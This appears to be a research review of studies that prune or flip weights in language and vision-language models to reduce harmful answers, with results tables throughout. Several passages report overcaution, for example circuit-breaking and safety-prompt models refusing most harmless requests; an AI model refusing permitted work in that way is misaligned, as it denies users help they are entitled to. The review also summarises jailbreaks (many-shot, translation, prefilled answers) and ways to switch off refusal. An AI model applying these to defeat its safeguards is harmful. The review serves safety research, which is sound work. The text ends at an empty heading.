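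*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the loss of safety to a shift in the model's internal representations. The model learned to refuse on text, and adding an image moves its representations away from those that text alone produces. Adjusting them while the model runs restores much of its safety without retraining. If so, the refusal mechanism survives visual training, but image inputs don't activate it properly. *SafetyReminder* describes a related delay, in which a jailbroken vision-language model begins a harmful answer but identifies it as harmful by the end.

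### Pruning LLaVA with text alone

Si and colleagues applied their beam search to LLaVA with the settings they had used for Mistral, and used the same text-only prompts to choose which weights to prune. They then tested the model on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that come with images.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned LLaVA | 17.1% | 17.0% | 7.88 |
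| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 7.06 |
| Safety prompt | 2.49% | 66.3% | 6.36 |
| Beam search pruning | 1.96% | 26.3% | 6.45 |

Pruning removed nearly nine-tenths of the unsafe answers. It raised over-refusal by about 9 percentage points, compared with 23 points in Mistral-7B. Utility fell by 1.43 points. This drop is larger than the one in Mistral-7B and is hard to reconcile with the "negligible degradation" that Si and colleagues report.

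The safety prompt is a single sentence asking the model to refuse unsafe questions and explain why. It reduced unsafe answers almost as much as pruning did, so the unpruned model could already refuse most of these requests when told to. But it also made the model refuse two-thirds of harmless requests, far more than pruning did. For circuit breaking, Si and colleagues used a publicly released version of LLaVA, which again blocked every harmless request that looked suspicious. But it had a higher utility score than the pruned model on ordinary questions about images, so a user who never asked anything suspicious might prefer it.

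Si and colleagues measured over-refusal with the same text prompts they had used for the language models. The 26.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the pruned model refuses harmless questions about images, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife. If pruning made LLaVA refuse more of these questions, this test would not detect the change.

### Whether the language part is enough

Si and colleagues conclude that safety can be enforced "through the language component alone". This could mean that changing only the language model's weights is enough, or that text data is enough to decide which weights to change. The first claim is not very surprising, since the language model generates every word of the answer, but the second is much less certain.

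Lee, Kim and colleagues found that safety training on text carried over poorly to images. They gave Tulu 2, which had no previous preference training, visual training and then DPO on text-only safety preferences. Attack success fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on requests with images. With preference data that included images, it fell to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images. Safety training on images can also carry over poorly to text. When they added safety examples containing images to Llama 2's visual training, attack success was 3.1% on images but 44.8% on text.

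These results are difficult to compare with Si and colleagues'. Both groups used MM-SafetyBench, but the Tulu 2 model's attack success rate was 96.0% before safety training, whereas LLaVA's unsafe rate was 17.1% before pruning. The groups used different models and different versions of Llama Guard, and Si and colleagues also counted any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe. The large gap suggests that the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

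Pruning may also carry over to images because it makes the model more likely to refuse suspiciously worded questions, whatever the image shows. It would then help with harmful requests whose text reveals the intention, but help less when the text is innocuous and the harmful part is in the picture. Si and colleagues report a single number for the whole benchmark, so their results do not show whether pruning works in both cases.

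### Unsafe Weights Manipulation

Image encoders can also contribute to unsafe output. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from web data to match images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it scores how similar an image and a caption are instead of writing answers. In *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2026) tried to make CLIP safer by changing some of its weights without any training.

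Their method compares the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. For the weight θ_ij, which connects input *i* to output *j* in a matrix with *n* inputs and *m* outputs, the score on one example is

$$\phi_{ij} = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|z_k\|\,|\theta_{kj}|\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|z_i\|\,|\theta_{ik}|\Big)$$

where *z_i* is the activation of input *i*. The first bracket is the average signal that reaches output *j*, and the second is the average signal that input *i* sends out. D’Incà and colleagues divide this score by the standard deviation of the input's activation, average it over the safe and the unsafe examples separately, and take the ratio of unsafe to safe.

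Because the weight θ_ij is only one of many terms in each sum, the score depends mostly on the channels that the weight connects and very little on the weight itself, as with Si and colleagues' ratio. In the text encoder, D'Incà and colleagues also multiply the ratio by the size of the weight, which made the method much more effective. Doing the same in the image encoder left the model unable to match images with captions.

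In each layer they edit, they reverse the sign of the smallest group of weights that accounts for 2% of the total score. A weight *w* with input *x* then contributes −*wx* to the output instead of *wx*, which is twice the change that setting the weight to zero would cause. The method is a poor test of whether the model needs those weights for unsafe behaviour, because the reversed weights also add a new signal.

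D'Incà and colleagues edit only output projections in the text encoder and second MLP matrices in the image encoder. These are the two kinds of matrix that Si and colleagues' search pruned in Mistral, but the match is weak evidence that unsafe behaviour is located there. The supplement to *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* shows that editing this combination gave the best balance of those tested, that editing the text encoder's MLPs ruined the model, and that almost all of the safety gain came from the text encoder.

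### Safety on safe inputs

D'Incà and colleagues measured safety using sets of four items: a safe image, an unsafe version of it, and a caption for each. They define a safe model as one that prefers the safe match even when the query is unsafe. Their SafeGround measures count how often a model makes the safe choice for both captions, both images, both safe queries, both unsafe queries, or all four queries (the group score).

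They compared their method with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety.

| Measure | CLIP | Unsafe Weights Manipulation | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption, chooses safe image | 73.1% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| Unsafe caption, chooses safe image | 5.2% | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Safe image, chooses safe caption | 87.4% | 91.4% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe image, chooses safe caption | 7.6% | 20.5% | 34.1% |
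| Group score | 1.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on 17 image classification tests | 72.7% | 61.3% | 54.2% |

Safe-CLIP did best on unsafe queries but did worse than the original CLIP on safe ones. Given a harmless caption, it chose the unsafe image about half the time. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that training for safety can make a model less safe on safe inputs, probably because the model loses useful knowledge.

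Safe-CLIP's training may explain this result more simply. It pulls the representations of unsafe items towards those of their safe counterparts. If this worked perfectly, the two images would have the same representation, and the model would choose between them at random for a harmless caption. The observed 50.1% is almost exactly the rate expected from random choice. This is still a problem for anyone using the model to search for images, but it could follow directly from the training's intended effect.

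The group score is also flawed because general damage to a model could raise it without making the model safer in any useful sense. A model makes all four safe choices only if the safe image and safe caption have the highest of the four similarity scores and the unsafe pair has the lowest. Two of the 24 possible orders satisfy this, so a model that assigned scores at random would get 8.3%, which is higher than all three models in the table. CLIP scores only 1.2% because it is good at matching captions with images, including unsafe captions with unsafe images.

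Damage alone doesn't explain the results of Unsafe Weights Manipulation, because the model went from choosing the safe caption for a safe image 87.4% of the time to 91.4%. Random errors would have pushed that figure down towards 50%. But the method also lowered classification accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. D'Incà and colleagues compare it with two gradient-based pruning methods, which did worse, but not with reversing a matched random set of weights.

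They also applied the method to the image encoder of LLaVA-v1.5 13B and asked the model to caption unsafe images. The share of captions with unsafe content fell from 31.7% to 21.9%, and the captions were only slightly less accurate. Using Safe-CLIP as the image encoder reduced the share to 8.0% with no loss of accuracy, and editing Safe-CLIP's weights as well reduced it to 3.5%. Safe-CLIP, the training-based method, was clearly better in this test, despite its weaknesses on SafeGround.

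These results show that interventions can also be made outside the language model. However, describing an unsafe picture is different from helping with a harmful request. An image encoder that represents violence less clearly might make captions milder without making the language model any less likely to answer dangerous questions.

### Compression that weakens safety

Pruning methods for compressing a model usually keep the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, so they may remove weights that refusal depends on. Li, Yi and colleagues used one such method, Wanda, to set half of the language model's weights to zero in six vision-language models, and all six became less safe.

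Their method, Hierarchical Safety Realignment, puts a few of the removed weights back. It first switches off each attention head in turn to find those that most affect the model's response to harmful requests. Within these heads, it then restores removed weights that score highly on examples of refusal and reasonably well on ordinary examples. The table gives average attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests with images.

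| Model | Original | Half of weights pruned | After restoration | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88% | 14.47% | 11.02% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.77% | 22.24% | 16.78% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69% | 17.60% | 14.57% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30% | 18.12% | 17.09% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85% | 17.71% | 16.99% | 15% |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.69% | 8.98% | 7.93% | 17% |

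Si and colleagues call LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Its full recovery was a small improvement, because the loss was only about 28 answers out of 968. The result also depended on the settings. Li, Yi and colleagues report the best setting they tried, and the others left the attack success rate between about 15% and 16.6% on the same test requests.

Qwen2-VL provides stronger evidence. Restoring 1.6 of every million pruned weights, or roughly 5,000 in total, prevented about 53 of 215 harmful answers. So few weights could hardly have repaired the model in general, although its average score on ordinary tests also rose slightly, from 76.1 to 77.3. However, restoring them did not recover most of the lost safety, so either refusal depends on many other weights or the pruned model was too damaged to use the restored ones properly.

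Li, Yi and colleagues also suggest that some weights harm safety, because restoring whole attention heads worked less well than restoring selected weights. They tested this in two models, and the difference was two answers out of 500 in one and one out of 500 in the other, which could easily be chance.

### Unsafe and safe subnetworks

Si and colleagues try to remove an unsafe subnetwork, while Li, Yi and colleagues look for safety weights to restore. In March 2026, Li, Wang and Duan proposed in their work on safety-potential pruning that vision-language models contain a dormant safety subnetwork. All three studies treat safety as depending on a sparse set of the network's weights, and assume that the model can behave more safely without learning anything new.

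The unsafe and safe versions can also describe the same change. If a model refuses when the signals for refusing outweigh the signals for complying, removing weights that support compliance would have the same effect on its answers as strengthening a dormant tendency to refuse. Someone who saw only that unsafe answers fell from 17.1% to 1.96% could say that pruning had removed an unsafe ticket or that it had uncovered a safe subnetwork.

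Li, Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hasan, Rugina and Wang that lightly compressing aligned language models made them more resistant to jailbreaks, perhaps by sharpening their attention. Some of the improvement in LLaVA might therefore come from light pruning in general, rather than from removing weights linked to unsafe answers. Pruning LLaVA by the same small amount with standard Wanda scores would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of weights.

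Si and colleagues did not report testing the pruned LLaVA with refusal switched off. As with Mistral, such a test would help show whether the model had lost the ability to write harmful answers or only refused more often.

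## How alignment training changes the weights behind harmful responses

Unlike Si and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues tested their pruned models with refusal switched off. They published the work in April 2026 as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, and a later version has a new title and more cautious conclusions. They found that harmful answers depend on a few weights, which are more separate from other abilities in aligned models than in most of the pre-trained models they tried. This suggests that alignment training helped separate them.

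### A very small set of weights

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In each model, the researchers pruned the weights selected using signed SNIP scores and the set difference. They selected the weights using requests from the AdvBench dataset, then tested the pruned models on requests from the HEx-PHI dataset about adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. In the mildest stress test, they wrote the start of the model's answer, and in the most severe one they also switched off its refusal.

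The pruned sets contain 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 1,250 to 2,500 weights in each of Llama's 32 layers if spread evenly. Si and colleagues set out to prune 3%, a share 3,000 to 6,000 times as large, probably in large part because their ratio selects whole input channels rather than single weights.

Harmful answers also use weights outside this small set. For Llama, the chosen setting began with the top 0.004% of weights by harm score. If the final set was 0.001% of the model or less, the method spared at least three-quarters of these candidates because they were also important to ordinary text. The protected group was only 0.07% of the model, so an overlap this large can't be chance. Most of the weights that matter most to harmful answers seem to be necessary for other things too, and pruning removes only the small remainder.

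When the researchers began the answer for the model, pruning that remainder lowered the average StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to zero in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by about 4 percentage points in both models.

The results are less uniform when refusal is also switched off. Pruning then cut Llama's harmfulness score on HEx-PHI roughly in half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion weights) and 0.46 (32 billion). The unpruned versions scored 0.64 and 0.66 on AdvBench. If they would score about the same on HEx-PHI, pruning removed about 80% of the smaller model's measured harmfulness and about 30% of the larger one's.

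Pruning did much better on AdvBench requests that the researchers had set aside for validation, with reductions of 97% in Llama and the smaller Qwen and 92% in the larger Qwen. But these requests resemble the ones used to choose the weights, and the researchers also used them to compare pruning settings, so the HEx-PHI figures are a better guide to how the pruned models would respond to new requests.

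Orgad and colleagues also tried two other kinds of attack. In the first, they translated harmful requests into nine languages and added a known jailbreak instruction, which gave the unpruned models average scores between 0.15 and 0.34. Pruning cut these scores by more than 99%. In the second, they filled prompts with up to 256 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. At 256 examples, pruning lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.02 in the smaller Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.01 in the larger one, but only from 0.43 to 0.24 in Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama scored no lower than the original. Neither attack disables refusal inside the model, so some of the improvement may come from stronger refusal.

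### The factual-knowledge control

The controls with matched random weights and next-ranked weights make it unlikely that general damage explains these results. But they don't test whether the method can isolate any ability, so harmful behaviour may not be unusual in this respect.

Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored the weights on those answers, and pruned at many cut-offs. In all three models, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Pruning for harm, by contrast, had sharply reduced harmfulness while hardly changing factual accuracy.

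The comparison isn't quite even, however. In both cases the method protected the weights most important to ordinary instructions and answers. When the researchers pruned for harm, they measured the loss of ordinary knowledge as the side effect, and the method was already protecting something close to that knowledge. When they pruned for facts, they measured the loss of harmful ability, which nothing protected. Losing factual knowledge should also lower the StrongREJECT score directly, because the score depends partly on how specific an answer is. A closer control would prune for facts while protecting the weights most important to harmful answers.

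The control shows that the method can't isolate every ability, but Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable, and their own work indicates that refusal is one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies a very similar method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also uses signed scores to choose which weights to prune and unsigned scores to choose which to protect. If many trained behaviours are separable in this way, harmfulness is less of a special case than it now appears.

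### Transfer between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. They chose weights using requests from one category, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. They left out requests that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which also concerns privacy. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For example, pruning weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions on physical harm.

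In every model, the sets of weights for two kinds of harm also overlapped more with each other than with a set chosen for answering TriviaQA questions, where the overlap was close to zero. TriviaQA is a rather distant comparison because its answers are short facts, while harmful answers are often long and full of instructions. The method excluded the weights most important to ordinary instruction-following, which should remove much of this difference in style, but comparing against a set chosen for harmless how-to answers would have been a stricter test.

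The role of the shared weights is also uncertain. They might help the model write harmful content of any kind, or lead it to comply with requests it detects as harmful. Either role would produce transfer between categories. The stress tests with refusal switched off support the first explanation more strongly in the smaller Qwen, where little harmful ability remained, than in Llama, where about half remained.

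Even a set of weights that works across categories may not be the only one that does. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, studied models prompted to lie. They compared two rules for choosing weights, both based on how active the input channels were when the prompt asked for false answers and when it asked for true ones. One rule took a set difference, and the other ranked weights by the size of the contrast. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.04, but weakening, deleting or reversing either set made the models more honest. On one benchmark, the average share of honest answers rose from 63.0% to 76.6% with the set difference and to 84.9% with the ranking. Lying on instruction is different from giving harmful responses, and these edits covered up to 4%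 of each matrix, but the result makes it risky to call any one set of weights the mechanism behind a behaviour.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend largely on different weights from those behind answers to harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues pruned the harmful-response weights and then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. The pruning reduced misbehaviour on unrelated requests only in some cases, and by much less than pruning weights chosen using the bad advice itself. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice usually reduced the misbehaviour caused by the others as well. This evidence comes from the effects of pruning, and the researchers did not measure how many weights the harmful-response and bad-advice sets have in common.

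### Separability curves

To compare models at different stages of training, the researchers measured how separable harmful answers are from ordinary ability. They pruned each model many times, varying how many weights they removed and how many they protected, and plotted harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. If the two are highly separable, harmfulness falls almost to zero before accuracy starts to fall, so the curve bends sharply. If they rely on the same weights, they decline together and the curve is closer to a straight line.

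One way to summarise such a curve is to fix a budget *b* for the loss of accuracy and find the largest reduction in harm within it:

$$R(b) = \max_{U_0 - U \,\le\, b} \frac{H_0 - H}{H_0}$$

Here *H*₀ and *U*₀ are the harmfulness and accuracy of the unpruned model, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *H* and *U* are those of a pruned version. For example, the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B has a harmfulness of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.62. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy may fall to 0.57, and the best pruned version within that limit has a harmfulness of about 0.35, a reduction of 47.5%. In the instruct model, the same budget allows a reduction of 92.2%, from 0.58 to about 0.05.

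The table gives these reductions for AdvBench validation requests. In the middle columns, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. In the last column, they also switched off refusal, which they did only for the instruct models.

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction, budget 0.05 | Reduction, budget 0.10 | Reduction with refusal off, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | 0.66 | 47.5% | 57.2% | – |
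| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, pre-trained | 0.55 | 18.3% | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.70 | 65.5% | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pre-trained | 0.59 | 93.5% | 97.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pre-trained | 0.59 | 93.4% | 95.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
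| OLMo-3-7B, first pre-training stage | 0.70 | 37.1% | 47.1% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after selected text | 0.65 | 46.4% | 54.7% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after longer texts | 0.67 | 70.4% | 77.6% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after SFT | 0.59 | 82.4% | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 0.28 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Part of the difference between the two Llama models comes from refusal. An instruct model can stop and refuse even when someone else has begun its answer. At a budget of 0.05, pruning raised the refusal rate from 35% to 59% in the instruct model but only from 19% to 25% in the pre-trained one. Switching off refusal in the instruct model makes the comparison fairer. The reduction at the same budget was then 82.3%, still far above the pre-trained model's 47.5%, so increased refusal can't account for the whole difference.

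The researchers also scored the weights of the pre-trained and instruct models on somewhat different text. A pre-trained model does not reliably follow instructions, so they gave it the first ten tokens of each harmful answer from the jailbroken instruct model and let it continue. This difference seems unlikely to halve the reduction on its own, but it could contribute.

### From SFT to DPO in OLMo

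OLMo-3-7B provides the most detailed evidence, because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. After SFT, pruning mostly made the model more likely to refuse. Its refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and harmfulness fell by 82.4%. With refusal switched off, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 38.5%, leaving a harmfulness score of about 0.37.

After DPO, switching off refusal made little difference to the effect of pruning. With refusal off, the unpruned checkpoint scored 0.64, about the same as the SFT checkpoint under the same test, so it could still write harmful answers. Pruning lowered the score to about 0.04. The checkpoint after reinforcement learning gave almost the same result, and Orgad and colleagues note that this last stage included no further refusal training. They propose that early alignment training teaches the model to refuse, and that later training,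 possibly DPO, gathers the weights needed for harmful answers into a set that pruning can remove.

The training objectives may explain this. Unlike the SFT loss, the DPO loss includes the rejected answer, so if that answer is harmful, DPO acts directly on weights that help produce it. DPO could do this without changing weights throughout the model. If it visibly altered only 4% of a 7-billion-weight model, the smallest share that Mukherjee and colleagues found, that would still be 280 million weights, thousands of times more than the harmful-response set.

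The size of the jump after DPO depends heavily on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose. OLMo's accuracy on TriviaQA is only 0.43 to 0.45 after SFT and the later stages, so a limit of 0.10 lets it lose almost a quarter of its correct answers. The first version of the study set the limit at 10% of each model's accuracy, which is about 0.044 here. At that limit, with refusal off, the reductions differed little between stages, at 29.2% after SFT, 36.6% after DPO and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. The later version raised the limit slightly, to 0.05, and the reductions were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. The stages differ substantially at larger limits, but removing OLMo's harmful-response weights also lowers its accuracy.

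The budget may also miss some of the damage. Orgad and colleagues measured accuracy on the pruned model, then pruned it again to switch off refusal before measuring harmfulness. Neither step ruins a model on its own, but the two together might, which would also lower the harmfulness score. In their example answers from models pruned both ways, Llama produces garbled fragments of refusals and the 14-billion-weight Qwen repeats a single meaningless character. This is good evidence that the models were unable to answer these requests, not just refusing them. Testing the same doubly pruned models on ordinary questions would show whether they fail only on harmful ones.

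OLMo's training stages ran in a fixed order and used different data, so comparing its checkpoints can't isolate the effect of DPO. More training on safety examples of any kind might have had the same effect. Separability had also begun to rise before alignment training. At a budget of 0.05, the reduction rose from 46.4% to 70.4% during the stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and the checkpoint from that stage was also the first in which pruning increased refusal. The first version of the study called the shared mechanism an artefact of alignment training. The later version says only that the findings suggest a reorganisation, and that a definite conclusion requires an experiment in which researchers control the training. Such an experiment could start from one SFT checkpoint and compare DPO on safety preferences, DPO on harmless preferences and further SFT on refusals.

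### The Qwen models and the effect of size

The pre-trained Qwen models do not fit the simplest version of this account. Pruning at a budget of 0.05 reduced harmfulness by over 93% in both, as much as in nearly any aligned model. The absolute reduction was larger than in their instruct versions because harmfulness started at 0.59 in the pre-trained models and about 0.2 in the instruct versions.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data contained examples of aligned behaviour. Before pruning, the pre-trained model with 14 billion weights already refused 48% of requests, and the one with 32 billion refused 40%. After pruning, they refused 79% and 96%. Kissane and colleagues also found that an earlier pre-trained Qwen model refused harmful requests. If Orgad and colleagues are right, the type of data matters more than the stage of training in which it appears.

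The OLMo results suggest that learning to refuse is not enough to separate the weights that produce harmful answers from other weights. The pre-trained Qwen models might resemble OLMo after SFT, which lost most of its apparent separation when refusal was switched off. The published tests can't show whether this is so, because they switch off refusal only in instruct models. Across all the models and budgets, larger reductions in harm tended to accompany larger increases in refusal. The correlation was 0.66, so either measure accounts for about 43% of the variation in the other, although the calculation includes the same models several times.

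Separability also seems to depend on model size. Among Qwen2.5 instruct models, Orgad and colleagues found no useful separation at 1.5 billion weights. Pruning worked at 7 billion but reduced accuracy considerably, and it worked best at 14 and 32 billion. They conclude that separability increases with scale. However, this comparison tested the models only by writing the start of their answers for them, so the larger models' results may partly reflect a better ability to resume refusing. With refusal switched off, the 32-billion-weight model did worse than the 14-billion-weight one on AdvBench and much worse on HEx-PHI. The researchers advise against reading much into such differences because they did not search for the best settings for each model. The evidence for a size effect is therefore strongest between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, comes from a single model family, and supports few conclusions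 about models larger than 32 billion.

### Mistral and the unsafe-ticket account

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 behaves much like OLMo after SFT. Pruning at a budget of 0.10 reduced harmfulness by 90.4% when the model could still refuse, and its refusal rate rose from 40% to 82%. With refusal switched off, the same budget reduced harmfulness by only 39.7%, from 0.66 to about 0.40, and a budget of 0.20 reduced it by only 52.8%. Pruning therefore seems to reduce harmfulness in this model mostly by making it refuse more often.

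This fits Si and colleagues' results for version 0.2, where most of the drop in unsafe answers came from a higher refusal rate. It does not directly test their method, because they used a different version of the model, a different score and far heavier pruning. Pruning that much could have damaged the ability to write harmful answers in a way that removing a few tens of thousands of weights did not. Still, two very different methods made a Mistral model refuse far more often, and in the one case where researchers then switched off refusal, most of the harmful ability remained.

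The evidence on survival is more favourable to the unsafe-ticket account than the evidence on location. The pre-trained models scored between 0.55 and 0.70 for harmfulness when the researchers began the answer for them, so they could write harmful answers before any later training. The aligned models still could when refusal was off, which supports the idea that the ability survives from pre-training.

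If pre-training had also left this ability in a distinct subnetwork, pruning should have been able to remove it from the pre-trained models. In Qwen it could, although perhaps only by increasing refusal. Within a budget of 0.05, pruning reduced harm by only 47.5% in Llama, 18.3% in Mistral and 37.1% in the first OLMo checkpoint. The compact set in aligned models may therefore be partly a product of alignment training. It could consist of weights that already supported harmful answers but that the model came to rely on less for ordinary text, or alignment training could have moved part of the ability to new weights. Pruning the pre-trained Llama at the positions found in the instruct model would help distinguish these possibilities. A large drop in harm with little loss of accuracy would favour the inherited ticket, because it would show that the subnetwork was already there and the search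 had missed it.

### Sparse but not compact

A set containing only 0.001% of a model's weights is sparse, but those weights could still be scattered throughout the model. To test whether they lie close together, Orgad and colleagues pruned only the weights in a set that fell within a run of neighbouring layers, and looked for the shortest run that reproduced the effect of pruning the whole set. They decided beforehand to call a mechanism localised if pruning within a quarter of the layers or fewer came within 0.05 of the full effect on StrongREJECT.

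Refusal easily met this standard. Five neighbouring layers out of 32 were enough in Llama, six out of 48 in the smaller Qwen, and seven out of 64 in the larger one, all in the middle of the model. The weights behind harmful responses did not meet the standard. The table shows StrongREJECT scores with refusal switched off, where lower scores mean that pruning worked better.

| Model | Whole set pruned | First half of layers only | Second half only | Best run of half the layers |
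|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In Llama, pruning a run of 16 layers near the start of the model worked as well as pruning the whole set. Pruning the best run of eight layers within those 16 gave a score of 0.61, not much below the unpruned model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, pruning half the layers was never enough, so the researchers did not try quarters. A quarter would be unlikely to work, but the search does not strictly rule it out, because the effects of pruning don't simply add up.

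In the smaller Qwen, the effects of pruning were far from additive. Pruning the selected weights in only one half of the model left a score of 0.70 or 0.63, depending on the half, which is about what one would expect from an unpruned model. Pruning them in both halves lowered the score to 0.13. Perhaps either half can compensate for damage to the other. If so, the harmful-response weights are parts of several overlapping routes rather than a single step that every harmful answer must pass through.

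One weakness of the comparison with refusal is that the researchers used the much larger set of refusal weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method instead of their own smaller set. A few layers of that larger set probably still contain far more weights than the entire harmful-response set, which would make it easier for a short run of layers to succeed. Repeating the search with the smaller set would show whether refusal is really so much more concentrated.

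Current evidence suggests that disrupting a few neighbouring layers can stop these models from refusing, whereas the few weights behind harmful responses are widely scattered. Monitoring or editing a few neighbouring layers could therefore affect whether a model refuses while leaving most of its ability to write harmful answers untouched.

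## What pruning leaves behind

When Orgad and colleagues switched off refusal, their pruned models still scored lower for harmfulness than the unpruned ones, so pruning had damaged more than the tendency to comply. The models may have lost the knowledge behind harmful answers, or only the ability to write them. A little further training may restore the ability if the knowledge is still there, but a model without the knowledge would have to learn it again from new text. The researchers also tested what the pruned models could still do with harmful requests besides answering them.

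### Generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

The test covered four abilities. For generation and refusal, the researchers gave the model unaltered harmful requests, scored its answers with StrongREJECT and counted its refusals. For explanation, they asked the model why a request was harmful, and another language model graded the reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, coverage and clarity. For detection, they asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a request was harmful, using both harmful requests and harmless counterparts.

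The pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation. To get past these refusals, the researchers wrote the first few words of the reply for the first four rows of the table, but not for the last two.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
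| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.18 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Requests for explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Requests for detection refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

Llama's harmfulness score fell by more than 90%, but the score for its explanations fell by only about an eighth, measured from the bottom of the scale. Qwen's explanation score fell by over a quarter on the same measure. Orgad and colleagues conclude that generating harmful content depends on different weights from recognising it and reasoning about it. In ordinary use, however, the pruned models refuse to give these explanations.

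The explanations are also weak evidence that dangerous knowledge survives, since a person can explain why poisoning someone is wrong without knowing anything about poisons. A stricter test would use factual questions about the dangerous subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. Pruning lowered accuracy on TriviaQA only slightly, which is some indirect evidence that the facts are still there.

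Detection worsened more than the headline result suggests. Llama's accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless requests, fell from 98.5% to 84%. Guessing would score 50%, so Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. All of the added errors were false alarms, which suggests that pruning made Llama more likely to label requests harmful, perhaps for the same reason that it refuses more. Qwen raised more false alarms and also missed more harmful requests, so it seems to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

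Pruning the weights behind the other abilities affected the two models differently. In Qwen, removing the weights for explanation lowered the quality of explanations to 3.7 but raised the harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51, possibly because some of those weights also support refusal. In Llama, removing them made most replies to harmful requests incoherent, whether the model was supposed to explain or to comply, but left its trivia answers almost unchanged. Llama can lose the ability to write harmful answers and keep the ability to explain harm, but this experiment did not produce the reverse.

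In Llama, the researchers could not separate harm detection from other abilities. As they pruned more heavily, detection, factual accuracy and coherence declined together and then collapsed. In Qwen, they found a set of weights for detection, and after they removed it, the model called every request harmless. It may have stopped recognising harm, or it may only have stopped answering "yes". Its average accuracy on a group of standard reasoning tests also fell, from 0.66 to 0.51. That group includes a set of yes-or-no questions, so the second explanation is worth checking.

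Pruning refusal left the models able to answer harmful requests fluently but made them worse at explaining why those requests were harmful. After the heavier of two versions of this pruning, Qwen wrote coherent but wrong explanations. It objected to a request about pirated software because the word "pirate" was ambiguous, and to a request about cyberattacks because they would be expensive. Refusal and harmful generation can therefore each be removed without the other, as Orgad and colleagues say, but removing refusal also impaired explanation.

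The sets of weights for the four abilities overlapped little. The Jaccard index was below 0.033 for every pair, so two sets of equal size would share at most about 6% of their weights. Even with so little overlap, one ability can evidently depend on another.

### Recovery after further training

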